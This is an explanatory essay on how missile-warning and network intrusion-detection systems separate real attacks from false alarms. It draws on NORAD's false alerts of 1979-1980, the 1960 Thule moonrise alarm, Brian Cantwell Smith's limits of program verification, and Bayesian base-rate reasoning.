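# Can a machine that cannot verify its inputs tell a real attack from a spurious one?

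## What can a machine know from inputs it cannot check?

An automated defence system watches for attacks and then warns people, recommends a response or carries one out. Examples include missile-warning networks, air-defence batteries and the software that guards computer networks against intruders. The inputs to these systems are reports, meaning pieces of data about the world, such as a radar return or a line in a server's log, which may or may not match the facts. A machine can be designed to compare reports with one another, but all its information about the world arrives as reports. It can therefore "know" something only in the sense that its verdicts vary dependably with the facts. Philosophers have long asked how dependable such verdicts can be when some reports are wrong, and the question has had practical importance since the first missile-warning radars.

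### From event to response

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and the system compared its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, ground radars tracked the missile as a solid object, which gave a second report based on a different physical effect. This pairing is called dual phenomenology. Computers analysed the readings, and communication lines carried the results to four command posts, including that of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado.

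The officers at those posts then confer in up to three stages. In the first, a missile display conference, they review what the sensors have picked up. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can direct first steps to protect the forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would include the President. The whole process has to be quick because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine can take less.

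Network intrusion detection follows the same order at a far higher rate. Someone connects to a server, and a monitoring program records the connection. A detection rule raises an alert when a record matches its pattern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes such a rule as a standing query over the stream of records. Analysts in a security operations centre then triage the alert, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) defines as deciding whether it is justified or a false positive. A person or a machine then cuts off the intruder. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studies four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Since 2020, a special router there has handled some alerts automatically in real time, for instance by blocking the network addresses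 behind them.

Later stages in either chain can only work with what the earlier ones let through. A duty officer sees a missile attack as a number in a field on a display. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) makes the general point that the quality of alerts limits the quality of everything analysts and software do with them afterwards.

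### False alarms, misses and what counts as false

A warning system can signal an attack when there is none, which is a false alarm, or fail to signal a real one, which is a miss. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every faint launch will also react to many things that are not launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem".

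Whether an alarm is false depends on what it is taken to mean. According to *Alert Verification*, a paper on intrusion detection, an alert may mark a successful attack, a failed attack, or no attack at all. Yang and colleagues add the benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an innocent explanation in the organisation's business. Benign triggers made up 49 per cent of the Illinois alerts, and failed attempts at least 27 per cent. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed practitioners for *99% False Positives* and likewise concluded that most apparent false positives are true alarms with a legitimate cause. Missile warning has the same ambiguity, because a real launch may not be part of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the projected threat from one of them was so odd that the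 Americans held a threat assessment conference.

### Where a spurious attack comes from

A spurious attack is an apparent attack with no real one behind it, and it can have four kinds of origin.

The most common spurious input in missile warning comes from a real object or event that resembles an attack but that nobody staged to fool the sensors. Some phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give infrared readings close to those of a missile. In 1960, the rising moon set off an alarm at a radar in Greenland. In October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of launch and impact.

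An internal fault can produce a false warning without any outside event. At about 2:26 in the morning on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Investigators traced the false warning to a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that composed NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test that the lines were open, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles, and the circuit was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

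Test data can also reach the live system. On November 9, 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, and the result looked like a mass raid.

In deception, a person designs the input to be believed. A decoy can imitate a missile, and an intruder can flood analysts with alerts by sending traffic that matches a detection rule. The same skill can hide a real attack. The rocket body, the simulated raid, the Soviet training launches and the faulty circuit caused the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and 1980. None involved an enemy trying to fool the system, so the record doesn't measure how well it would have coped with one.

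### What it could mean to verify a report

"Verify" can mean several things, including confirming who sent a report, which engineers do with cryptographic authentication. Authentication would not have helped on June 3, because the false messages did come from NORAD, over its own circuits.

Another task is to confirm that the equipment works, which was the purpose of much of the repair after June 1980. NORAD added programs that trace a message through its preparation to check that what goes out matches what came in, and a stronger mathematical check for transmission errors. It also installed a display that let its own staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. These measures guard against a circuit that corrupts zeros. They would not stop a simulated raid that has already entered the computer as data, because the system would transmit that false data without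 error.

The hardest task is to confirm that the report is true. Strategic Air Command changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer compares NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors. This can expose a fault at NORAD, but it doesn't show whether the sensors are right. To test a satellite's report, the officer needs a radar's, and a radar can also be wrong, as the rocket body showed. A second radar, a pilot's sighting or a telephone call to someone near the supposed target would each add another report that could fail in its own way. The checking may become very good, but it still only compares reports with other reports.

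Philosophers call this a regress of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the sceptic's version, in which a chain of reasons is endless, stops somewhere, or runs in a circle, and none of the three seems to justify anything. Donald Davidson concluded that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". John McDowell objected that perceptual experience can be a reason too. Ginsborg (2006), in *Reasons for Belief*, answers that experience is a reason only in a different sense from the one Davidson had in mind. The dispute has a counterpart in machines. Radiation from a burning motor causes a current in an infrared detector, so the machine is in contact with the world, but a sunlit surface can also cause a current, and the current alone does not identify its source. In practice, designers take the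 sceptic's second option and choose a point at which the system will accept the reports it has and act.

### When the inputs are identical

Let *x* be everything a decision-maker has received up to the moment of decision, including stored records and the timing of each message. A decision rule *d* assigns a response *d(x)* to every possible *x*. If a real attack and a spurious one would produce the same *x*, the rule gives the same response to both. If that response is an alarm, it is a false alarm when the attack is spurious, and if it is silence, the rule misses the real attack. Choosing the response at random does not solve the problem. A rule that sounds the alarm with probability *p* on this input has a false-alarm probability of *p* when the attack is spurious and a miss probability of 1 − *p* when it is real. These always add up to 1, so the designer can choose which error to risk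 but cannot eliminate both.

This result applies to people as well as programs. If a duty officer receives the same *x*, *d* is whatever that officer would do. When people outperform a machine, they usually have more information. On June 3 the staff at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The call gave them an input that the machine behind the display did not have. Faster computers and better algorithms don't change the result either, because they still receive the same *x*. Computer scientists use this form of argument to prove that certain tasks are impossible in a network. If a machine's local record is the same in two situations that call for different outputs, it must get one of them wrong.

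The idea is much older than computers. Zeno, the founder of the Stoic school, held that some impressions guarantee their own truth because they come from a real object, match it exactly and could not be false. Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BC, agreed that many impressions are true and have the right cause, but denied that any of them guarantee their own truth. His detailed arguments have not survived, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) reconstructs two lines of argument from later debates. One relied on objects that nobody can tell apart, such as twins, eggs or two wax impressions of the same seal. The other relied on dreams, illusions and madness, where the fault is in the perceiver. In both, a false impression can have exactly the content and character of a true one. The decaying rocket body is an example of the first kind, because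 one object was mistaken for another, and the faulty circuit is an example of the second, because the fault was in the system itself.

### How often can real and spurious attacks be told apart?

The argument applies only to inputs that are completely identical, and most real and spurious attacks produce inputs that differ in some way. When false missiles appeared on June 3, for example, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the display did not follow the sequence of a real launch, and different posts were shown different attacks. If the fault had produced the same steady, orderly raid on every screen, only the first of these reasons would have remained.

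Real and spurious attacks usually produce inputs that partly overlap, so a reading is more likely under an attack but can also occur without one. In an invented example, a satellite reading is either long or short, and 90 per cent of real launches give a long one, as do 5 per cent of look-alikes. A rule that sounds the alarm on every long reading misses 10 per cent of launches and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of look-alikes. These error rates add up to 15 percentage points, and no other rule that uses this reading alone has a lower total. To do better, the designer must measure something else or measure the same thing more finely.

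The sorting can work well. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four cases led to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever been held. This record is fairly good evidence about false alarms, but it can't show whether the system would miss a real attack, because there were none.

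The evidence from computer networks, which do suffer real attacks, is less reassuring. The Illinois centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent related to true attacks. Despite this volume, four of the eleven successful attacks in the period could not have been detected from the network alerts. The sample is small and comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from individual computers, which might have revealed more.

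Telling alerts apart also takes time. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At ten minutes each, even the lowest daily count in Illinois would give a team of nine 4,000 hours of work. Nobody investigates every alert this way, so the people who maintain detection rules look for a faster method.

Maintainers of detection rules usually respond to false alarms by adding an exclusion, an instruction to ignore a known harmless case. Dhananjeyan and U examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules, written in a format called Sigma. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks, including those of Microsoft's Defender security software. Defender's own upgrades also delete and restore these tasks, so every upgrade set off the rule. The maintainer therefore excluded all deletions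 by machine accounts, as opposed to personal ones. This stopped the false alarms, but it would also stop any alert about an intruder who deletes the tasks through a machine account. A Sigma rule of this kind checks each record without reference to earlier ones, and often nothing in the record separates the harmless case from the harmful one. The identical-inputs argument then applies in full to that record, though an analyst who looks up the upgrade schedule may settle the matter at once. Even when there is a difference, an attacker can sometimes fake it easily. Just by choosing a filename, a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location.

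### Trust as certainty and trust as reliability

Trusting a report can mean being certain that it is true, or knowing how reliable it is for a stated use. Arcesilaus's argument rules out certainty for machines and people alike, but it is a much weaker objection to known reliability. Barnes (1998), in *Arcesilaus (c.316–c.240 BC)*, notes that Arcesilaus himself recognised that a sceptic must live and act, and offered "the reasonable" as a criterion for action.

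The Stoics may have had an answer. On Shogry's reading in *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth*, an expert who thoroughly understands the limits of her own state of mind can assent only to reliable impressions, even though false ones would look the same to her. NORAD did something similar when it called routine conferences because technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor and odd readings were likely. It could not recognise a bad reading by its appearance but knew when to expect one, though that knowledge was also an input and could have been out of date.

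Reliability also depends on the surroundings. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, imagined a man named Henry who sees a barn from the road. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn. Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that he couldn't tell from real barns. His eyesight is just as good and he is still looking at a real barn, but it is now doubtful that he knows it is one. A detector's reliability depends on its surroundings in the same way. NIST (2003), the American standards institute, defines the false-alarm measure for intrusion detection as a rate in a given environment over a particular time. A rate measured on a quiet network may be worthless on a busy one, and an adversary can make it invalid without touching the sensor by sending harmless traffic that looks like an attack.

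How a warning is used matters as much as how often it is false. The display on June 3 would have been a terrible reason to launch an attack, but Hart and Goldwater judged it prudent that the bomber crews started their engines, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting the engines did not commit anyone to an attack.

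## How can a system follow its logic correctly and still be wrong?

A faulty circuit caused the false missile warnings of June 3, 1980. Twenty years earlier, a radar in the American warning network also caused a false alarm, but the official histories mention no broken part. The radar had detected a real object, the moon, and the system treated the moon's echoes as a missile attack.

### The moon over Thule

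In the autumn of 1960, the United States was starting to operate a radar station at Thule in Greenland, the first of three in its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, describes four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, that sent out radar energy in two flat fans at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer could use an object's direction, distance, height, course and speed to estimate its path and where it would land.

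On October 5, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into the lower fan. The alarm at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado went to level five, the highest at the time. A report followed twenty minutes later that something had entered the upper fan as well. But the computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also reports no impact predictions and adds that Strategic Air Command discounted the alarm too. But it mentions echoes in only one fan.

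A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles, returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds, but Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that they looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles. This can happen when a radar sends out repeated pulses, because a late echo of one pulse can be mistaken for a prompt echo of another. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule, describes the engineers' remedy, a device called the Moon Gater. It shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half whenever moonrise was due, so the receiver was tuned to another frequency by the time a lunar echo arrived.

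Other details of the story are much less certain. In the newspaper report *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, the radar signalled a single missile, while Time's *television actuals* describes more than a hundred unknown objects and McManus describes thousands of warnings. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the often-repeated claim that the system was 99.9 per cent certain of an attack, but Ray records only an alarm level. Wright also notes that some accounts describe calm checking and others a sense of panic. Time wrote of a "frantic flap" and bombers poised on runways, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the report was "quickly understood to be false".

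In the best-known version, told in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the NORAD officer in charge called off the alert on learning that Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, since the Soviets would hardly bomb their own leader. *The Limits of Correctness*, by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), also credits common sense, and mentions Khrushchev's visit, the newness of the system and the fairly relaxed state of international relations. The two official histories give only the missing impact predictions as the reason for doubting the alarm. The officers may have considered all of these reasons, but the official version matters here because it means the machine's own output contained a good reason to doubt the alarm.

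McManus instead recalls that the angles and speeds of the echoes did not fit the program's description of a real threat, and that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the system. If he is right, overload was partly to blame, and Thule is a less clear example of a machine following its rules. His account is probably second-hand, because he worked on the tracking radar, which Thule did not have until 1961. He also mistakenly places NORAD inside Cheyenne Mountain, when it was still in a building at Ent Air Force Base.

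On either account, the designers had not allowed for the moon. In Ray's summary, the Air Force asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. After the moon, more false reports came from electrical interference by vehicles and test equipment near the antennas, and then from satellites and their fragments. Engineers dealt with each cause after it had set off alarms.

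### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith wrote his paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove mathematically that programs are correct. Smith argued that such proofs for the programs in nuclear-weapons systems would not be a reason to feel safer.

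Smith argues that before anyone writes a program, a designer adopts a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the system will deal with. The model has to leave things out to be usable, and what it leaves out can matter. Some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so a cyclist may wait in vain for a green light. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got its green light, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

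The designer then uses the model's terms to write a specification, which states what the system should do, and a program, which states how to do it. For a milk round, the specification might be to make one delivery to each store by the shortest route, and the program would be the list of turns and stops. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. If *d(x)* is again the system's response to inputs *x*, and *S(x, y)* means that the specification permits response *y* to those inputs, the proof establishes *S(x, d(x))* for every *x* that the specification covers.

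That formula relates inputs to responses and doesn't refer to missiles. The designer settled separately, when choosing the model, whether a certain kind of input means that missiles are coming. If the moon is missing from the model, it will be missing from both the specification and the program, and the proof will still succeed. Smith concluded that there would have been no reason to expect a formal specification and proof to reveal the moonrise problem in 1960. He thought computer scientists should call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because it shows only that two descriptions of the same kind agree.

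Smith uses a program for factoring numbers to show how a proof can miss the designer's intention. The specification requires the program to take a number *C* and produce numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works, and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program should produce 2 and 7, but it produces 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to rule out the trivial answer. Smith then adds the condition that neither *A* nor *B* may be 1, and points out that the program could now answer −1 and −14. A further version, which he does not give, could require both numbers to be greater than 1. That would exclude the negative pair, but a prime such as 13 would have no permitted answer, so the specification would also need to state what the program should do with primes.

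The repairs to a specification for arithmetic soon come to an end, but Smith doubted that they would for most things in the physical world, even a refrigerator. A buyer who specifies the temperature, price, volume and power consumption has not ruled out a chilled plastic bag. A strict temperature requirement can also rule out a good refrigerator, which will fail it if somebody runs a toaster inside. People who read a contract fill these gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

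Smith still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces designers to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes as they do. He argued that simulation has the same limit as proof, because designers also base the simulated world on a model. If they leave out the moon, a program that mistakes the moon for missiles can pass every test.

This is true of a world that people write themselves, but less true of recordings. A month of real radar data from Thule would very probably have included a moonrise, even if nobody had thought of it. But like the American alarm record of 1979 and 1980, it could not have revealed missed attacks.

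Smith thought the only real test of a model was to use it in the actual setting, with room for failure. Thule had some room, because the moon revealed the mistake while the station was still being tested. Inspectors did not declare it ready for manual operation until the end of December 1960, or for automatic operation until a month later. Smith worried about systems that would have no such testing period, such as the space-based missile defence then under discussion. It would need an estimated ten million lines of code, and he hoped it would never be tested in the field.

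Thompson makes a parallel argument in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, with a more ordinary example. A billing program subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the rest. If the customer has used nothing more, the program sends a bill for £0.00. The subtraction is right, but nobody considered that case when writing the rule. The company can apologise and change the program. Thompson objects to automatic launch on warning, in which a computer would fire missiles as soon as it detected an attack, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. He concludes that no such system can ever be reliable without human supervision.

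### Valid reasoning from false premises

Logicians make a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises really are true. A simplified version of the reasoning at Thule would be:

- Anything that produces echoes of this kind is a missile.
- The radar has received echoes of this kind.
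- Therefore a missile is coming.

The argument is valid, but it is not sound because the first premise is false. A machine that draws this conclusion has made no logical error, and a proof that it applies the rule faithfully would be correct. The second premise can also be false, as it was when simulated data got into NORAD's computers in 1979. Verifying the program would not correct either premise, because the proof takes the rule from the specification and the data from outside the program.

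The factoring program went wrong for a different reason. Nobody believed anything false about numbers, but the programmer failed to write down everything that was wanted. This kind of mistake can be easier to find, because anyone who sees the answer 1 and 14 can compare it with what they had in mind. The error behind a false alarm isn't visible in the alarm itself, so somebody had to think of the moon, or wait for it to rise, to discover that the first premise at Thule was false.

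### Does every program depend on a model?

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argues that Smith's conclusion is too sweeping because it relies on two meanings of "model". If a model is any description that leaves something out, every program has one, but little follows from that. Calling a jacket red leaves out its size but is still true. To show that proofs always fall short, Smith needs the second meaning, in which a model is a stand-in that may differ from the real thing, like a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel.

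Some systems have to work from a simplified model of the world. A machine that controls a patient's drugs, for example, uses a model of the patient. But a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is about arithmetic itself, so its designer can establish that the requirement is right and then prove that the program meets it. Smith had already acknowledged that mathematics was a special case.

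Ladkin also answers the objection that hardware breaks. If *P* is what the system should do, the designer can specify "either the hardware has failed or *P*", and a broken chip will not make the proof false. This usefully separates the programmer's responsibility from the engineer's, but it wouldn't have helped the bomber crews on June 3, 1980. The hardware had failed, so the system would have met the specification even while sending out the false warning.

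Ladkin adapts an argument from George Berkeley, who criticised the theory that people perceive only ideas in their own minds. Berkeley objected that if this were so, nobody could compare an idea with the object it was supposed to resemble. Ladkin argues that if designers had access to the world only through models, they likewise could never tell whether a model was any good. Since they evidently can tell, at least sometimes, they must have some direct access to the world, and in those cases they could describe it in the specification without using a model.

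Ladkin is right that some programs can have complete proofs, but he lists the missile early-warning system among the cases in which it may be impossible to establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. In his example of a jacket, leaving out the size does no harm when considering the colour, because the colour doesn't depend on the size. A warning rule, however, is a claim about everything that could produce a certain pattern of echoes, and a single omitted object can make it false. Engineers can examine the moon directly once they have thought of it, but direct access to the world doesn't give them a complete list of things to examine.

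### Could a proof cover events that nobody foresaw?

Smith and Thompson wrote about systems whose designers had to describe the relevant circumstances in advance. A machine-learning system can learn regularities from data without anyone writing them down. One proposal is to use this ability to prove that a warning system will, with high probability, keep working in situations its engineers never considered. Such a proof would be very different from current program verification, and nobody has yet produced one.

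The proposal assumes a future system that learns to predict many kinds of raw data, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper headlines, and that keeps learning while in use and still predicts well in unfamiliar conditions. A simple way to turn this predictor into a warning system would be supervised training, in which people label each example according to whether a nuclear attack has begun. But there are no real examples of the kind of attack the system is meant to detect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki would be misleading examples because single bombers attacked a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Engineers could invent examples, but if they would forget to account for the moon when writing a specification, they would probably also forget it when inventing data.

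The proposal therefore uses no labels. A system that predicts the world well may already have an internal quantity that tracks whether a nuclear exchange has begun, because so many other things would depend on it. Researchers would have to find that quantity, which may be spread across many parts of the system. They would then have to prove that it belongs to a real pattern in the data, and that any better theory would have to agree with this pattern wherever the pattern had already predicted correctly. General relativity, for example, gives nearly the same results as Newton's theory in ordinary conditions. They would also have to prove that many different kinds of system, ideally including the human brain, would represent this quantity separately from everything else. Together, these proofs would give a mathematical reason to think that the machine's quantity corresponds to what people mean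 by a nuclear attack.

These two properties may not be enough, and the human concept itself may break down. Suppose every vehicle on the road is clearly either a car or a truck, and then manufacturers start selling vehicles at every point in between. No one could use a proof about the old categories to work out how to classify the new vehicles. At best, a system could detect that its categories no longer fit and call in a person.

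More basically, the proposal assumes that the system predicts accurately in unfamiliar conditions. Smith complained that nobody had a theory of how well a model fits the world, and a system that predicts this well already has a model that fits. The proposal therefore assumes a solution to the part of the problem that defeated the designers at Thule. People would still have to prove that they had correctly identified one of the system's internal quantities. That would be a considerable achievement, and the proposal does show that a proof could in principle cover unforeseen events. But the proof would hold only if the system predicted well, and the system still could not distinguish a real attack from a spurious one that produced identical inputs.

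### What verification of a neural network establishes

Engineers can already prove some things about neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from numerical weights adjusted during training. They often try to show that small changes to an input will not change the network's verdict. Let *d(x)* be the network's verdict on an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, and let *ε* be a small tolerance. A verifier tries to prove that *d(x′)* = *d(x)* for every *x′* in which each number is within *ε* of the corresponding number in *x*. It may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

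A network might label a radar track as a missile when its measured speed is 6 kilometres per second. A verifier might then prove that the label stays the same for every speed from 5.9 to 6.1, with the other measurements unchanged. Testing values one by one could never cover that whole range. But the proof does not establish that the track came from a missile. If the original label was wrong, the proof guarantees that the network will be wrong throughout the range.

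The proof also does not cover lunar echoes outside the range. A designer could use the verifier to prove a broader rule, such as one that the network never gives the highest alarm without a predicted point of impact. That rule would have prevented a top-level alarm on October 5, 1960. But somebody would have had to think of it first and decide that it would not also suppress a real warning, and Smith thought a proof could not supply those judgements.

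The training examples partly serve as Smith's specification, because the designer uses them to show which responses are wanted. As with the factoring program, a network can satisfy all of them in a way nobody intended. If every missile in the collection appears over the same stretch of horizon, a network may learn to respond to the location and ignore everything else about the track. Testing it on more examples from the same collection will not reveal this, for much the same reason that a simulation without a moon would not have revealed the fault at Thule.

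A set of training examples is only partly comparable to a written specification. A specification applies to every case its terms cover, including cases its author never pictured, whereas examples give answers only for themselves. What the network does with other inputs depends on its structure and how it was trained. It might therefore correctly handle a moonrise that no engineer had labelled, which a hand-written rule would do only by luck, but a perfect score on the examples is not evidence that it will. Missile warning has the further problem that every example of an attack is made up.

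### People reason from partial models too

Smith thought human reasoning had the same problem. He wrote that we should be uneasy about a plan for a computer to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and also about a plan for a person to decide that quickly. Both would be working from a partial model. If anyone at NORAD did reason that the Soviet Union would not attack while Khrushchev was in New York, they were relying on a model of how the Soviet government behaved, and nobody had proved that model correct either.

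Smith thought people differ from programs in what society asks of them. Armies expect soldiers to be reliable and to use judgement when their instructions do not fit the situation, rather than to be "correct" in the way a program is supposed to be. A court martial can punish a soldier who follows an order to murder civilians. Smith did not rule out a machine having that kind of responsibility, but he thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was nowhere near it. He added that even a responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do.

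His practical suggestion was that arms negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. The planners of BMEWS expected a missile's flight to last 33 to 46 minutes. The object over Thule took 20 minutes to get from one fan to the next. That strongly suggested it was not a missile, but only someone with time to wait could have observed it.

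## How likely is an attack once the alarm has sounded?

NORAD's staff could dismiss the Thule alarm because the computer had predicted no points of impact. If it had predicted some, they would have had to judge how likely it was that missiles were coming. To do so, they would have needed both the radar's error rates and an estimate of how likely an attack was before the radar detected anything.

### One alarm from a good sensor

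Bayes' rule combines the earlier estimate with the new report. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report during an attack divided by its probability when there is no attack.

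Suppose the odds of an attack in any given hour are one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of hours without an attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, so one alarm raises the odds to 990 in a million, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. A billion hours would contain about a thousand attacks, and the sensor would detect about 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real.

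A sensor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying silent when there is no attack. This is different from the chance that an attack is under way when the alarm sounds. Nobody could have calculated the "99.9 per cent certain" figure in the popular Thule story from the radar's error rates alone.

The alarm still raises the odds of an attack by a factor of 990, and a second sensor with independent errors could raise them further. If no alarm sounds, the odds fall to about one in a hundred million.

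For half of all alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be a million. Catching every attack would raise the ratio only from 990 to 1,000, so the designers would have to reduce false alarms to one in a million quiet hours, or about one every 114 years.

### Moving the threshold

Many sensors measure a quantity, such as the brightness of an infrared source, and sound the alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The table shows this trade-off for the sensor in the example, assuming that its readings follow one bell curve in quiet hours and another, equally wide but centred higher, during attacks.

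| Threshold | Attacks missed | Quiet hours with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| High | 25% | 0.0001% | 43% |

At the high threshold an alarm is nearly as likely to be real as not, but the sensor misses a quarter of all attacks. The last row also depends on the bell curve being accurate for readings that occur once in a million hours, and few engineers would have the data to check that. The moon's echoes at Thule came from a source the designers had left out, not from an extreme case of ordinary noise.

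*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that nobody can make false alarms less likely without making missed attacks more likely, or the reverse. That is true when the designer can only move the alarm threshold, but a better sensor can reduce both errors. The American warning system combined a low threshold with a series of conferences in which officers reviewed many doubtful detections and rejected nearly all of them.

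There is a mathematical limit to what any rule can achieve with a given set of inputs. Let *P(x)* be the probability of receiving input *x* during an attack, and *Q(x)* the probability of receiving it when there is none. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of |*P(x)* − *Q(x)*| over all possible inputs. It is 0 if attack and quiet produce the same inputs equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same input. For every rule:

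hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

The proof considers one input at a time. Each input that sets off the alarm adds *P(x)* to the hit rate and *Q(x)* to the false-alarm rate, so it adds *P(x)* − *Q(x)* to the difference between them. The designer gets the largest difference by sounding the alarm for exactly those inputs where *P(x)* is greater than *Q(x)*, and these contributions add up to the total variation distance. A rule that sometimes chooses at random cannot produce a larger difference. In the earlier example of long and short satellite readings, the distance between launches and look-alikes was 0.85, so the two error rates could not add up to less than 15 percentage points. When the inputs are identical, the distance is 0 and the hit rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate.

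However, the limit does not depend on the prior probability of an attack. For the bell curves in the table, the largest possible difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is 99.3 percentage points, with both error rates at about 0.34 per cent. Even at the threshold that gives this difference, only about 3 alarms in 10,000 would be real.

### The base rate in computer networks

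In the late 1990s the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection. He imagined a network that produces a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and two thirds of its alarms would be real. With the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate of the missile example, it would raise about a thousand false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

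The Illinois alerts that Yang and colleagues studied fit his argument. Only one in 10,000 related to a true attack. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each alert, the low end of the estimate in *SherAgent*, they would work nearly 1,700 hours for every alert related to a true attack.

If failed attempts counted as attacks, the base rate would be at least 27 per cent. A network defender can measure both figures because real attacks are frequent enough to count, whereas missile warning has no comparable record of real attacks.

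### What 147 alarms without an attack can show

The American conference record gives at least a rough limit on how likely an attack is after an alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They also counted 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, but some such alarms could still be real. If a share *p* of them were real, and each case were independent of the others, the chance of finding no attack among 147 would be (1 − *p*)^147, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 2 per cent. A statistical shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's frequency at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without one. Here that is 3/147, or about 2 per cent.

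As long as conditions stay the same, the record would be unlikely if more than about 2 per cent of such alarms were real. It is consistent with a rate of 1 per cent, one in a million or zero, so the limit is far too loose to establish the 0.1 per cent in the worked example. The 2 per cent limit is also not the probability that the next alarm is real.

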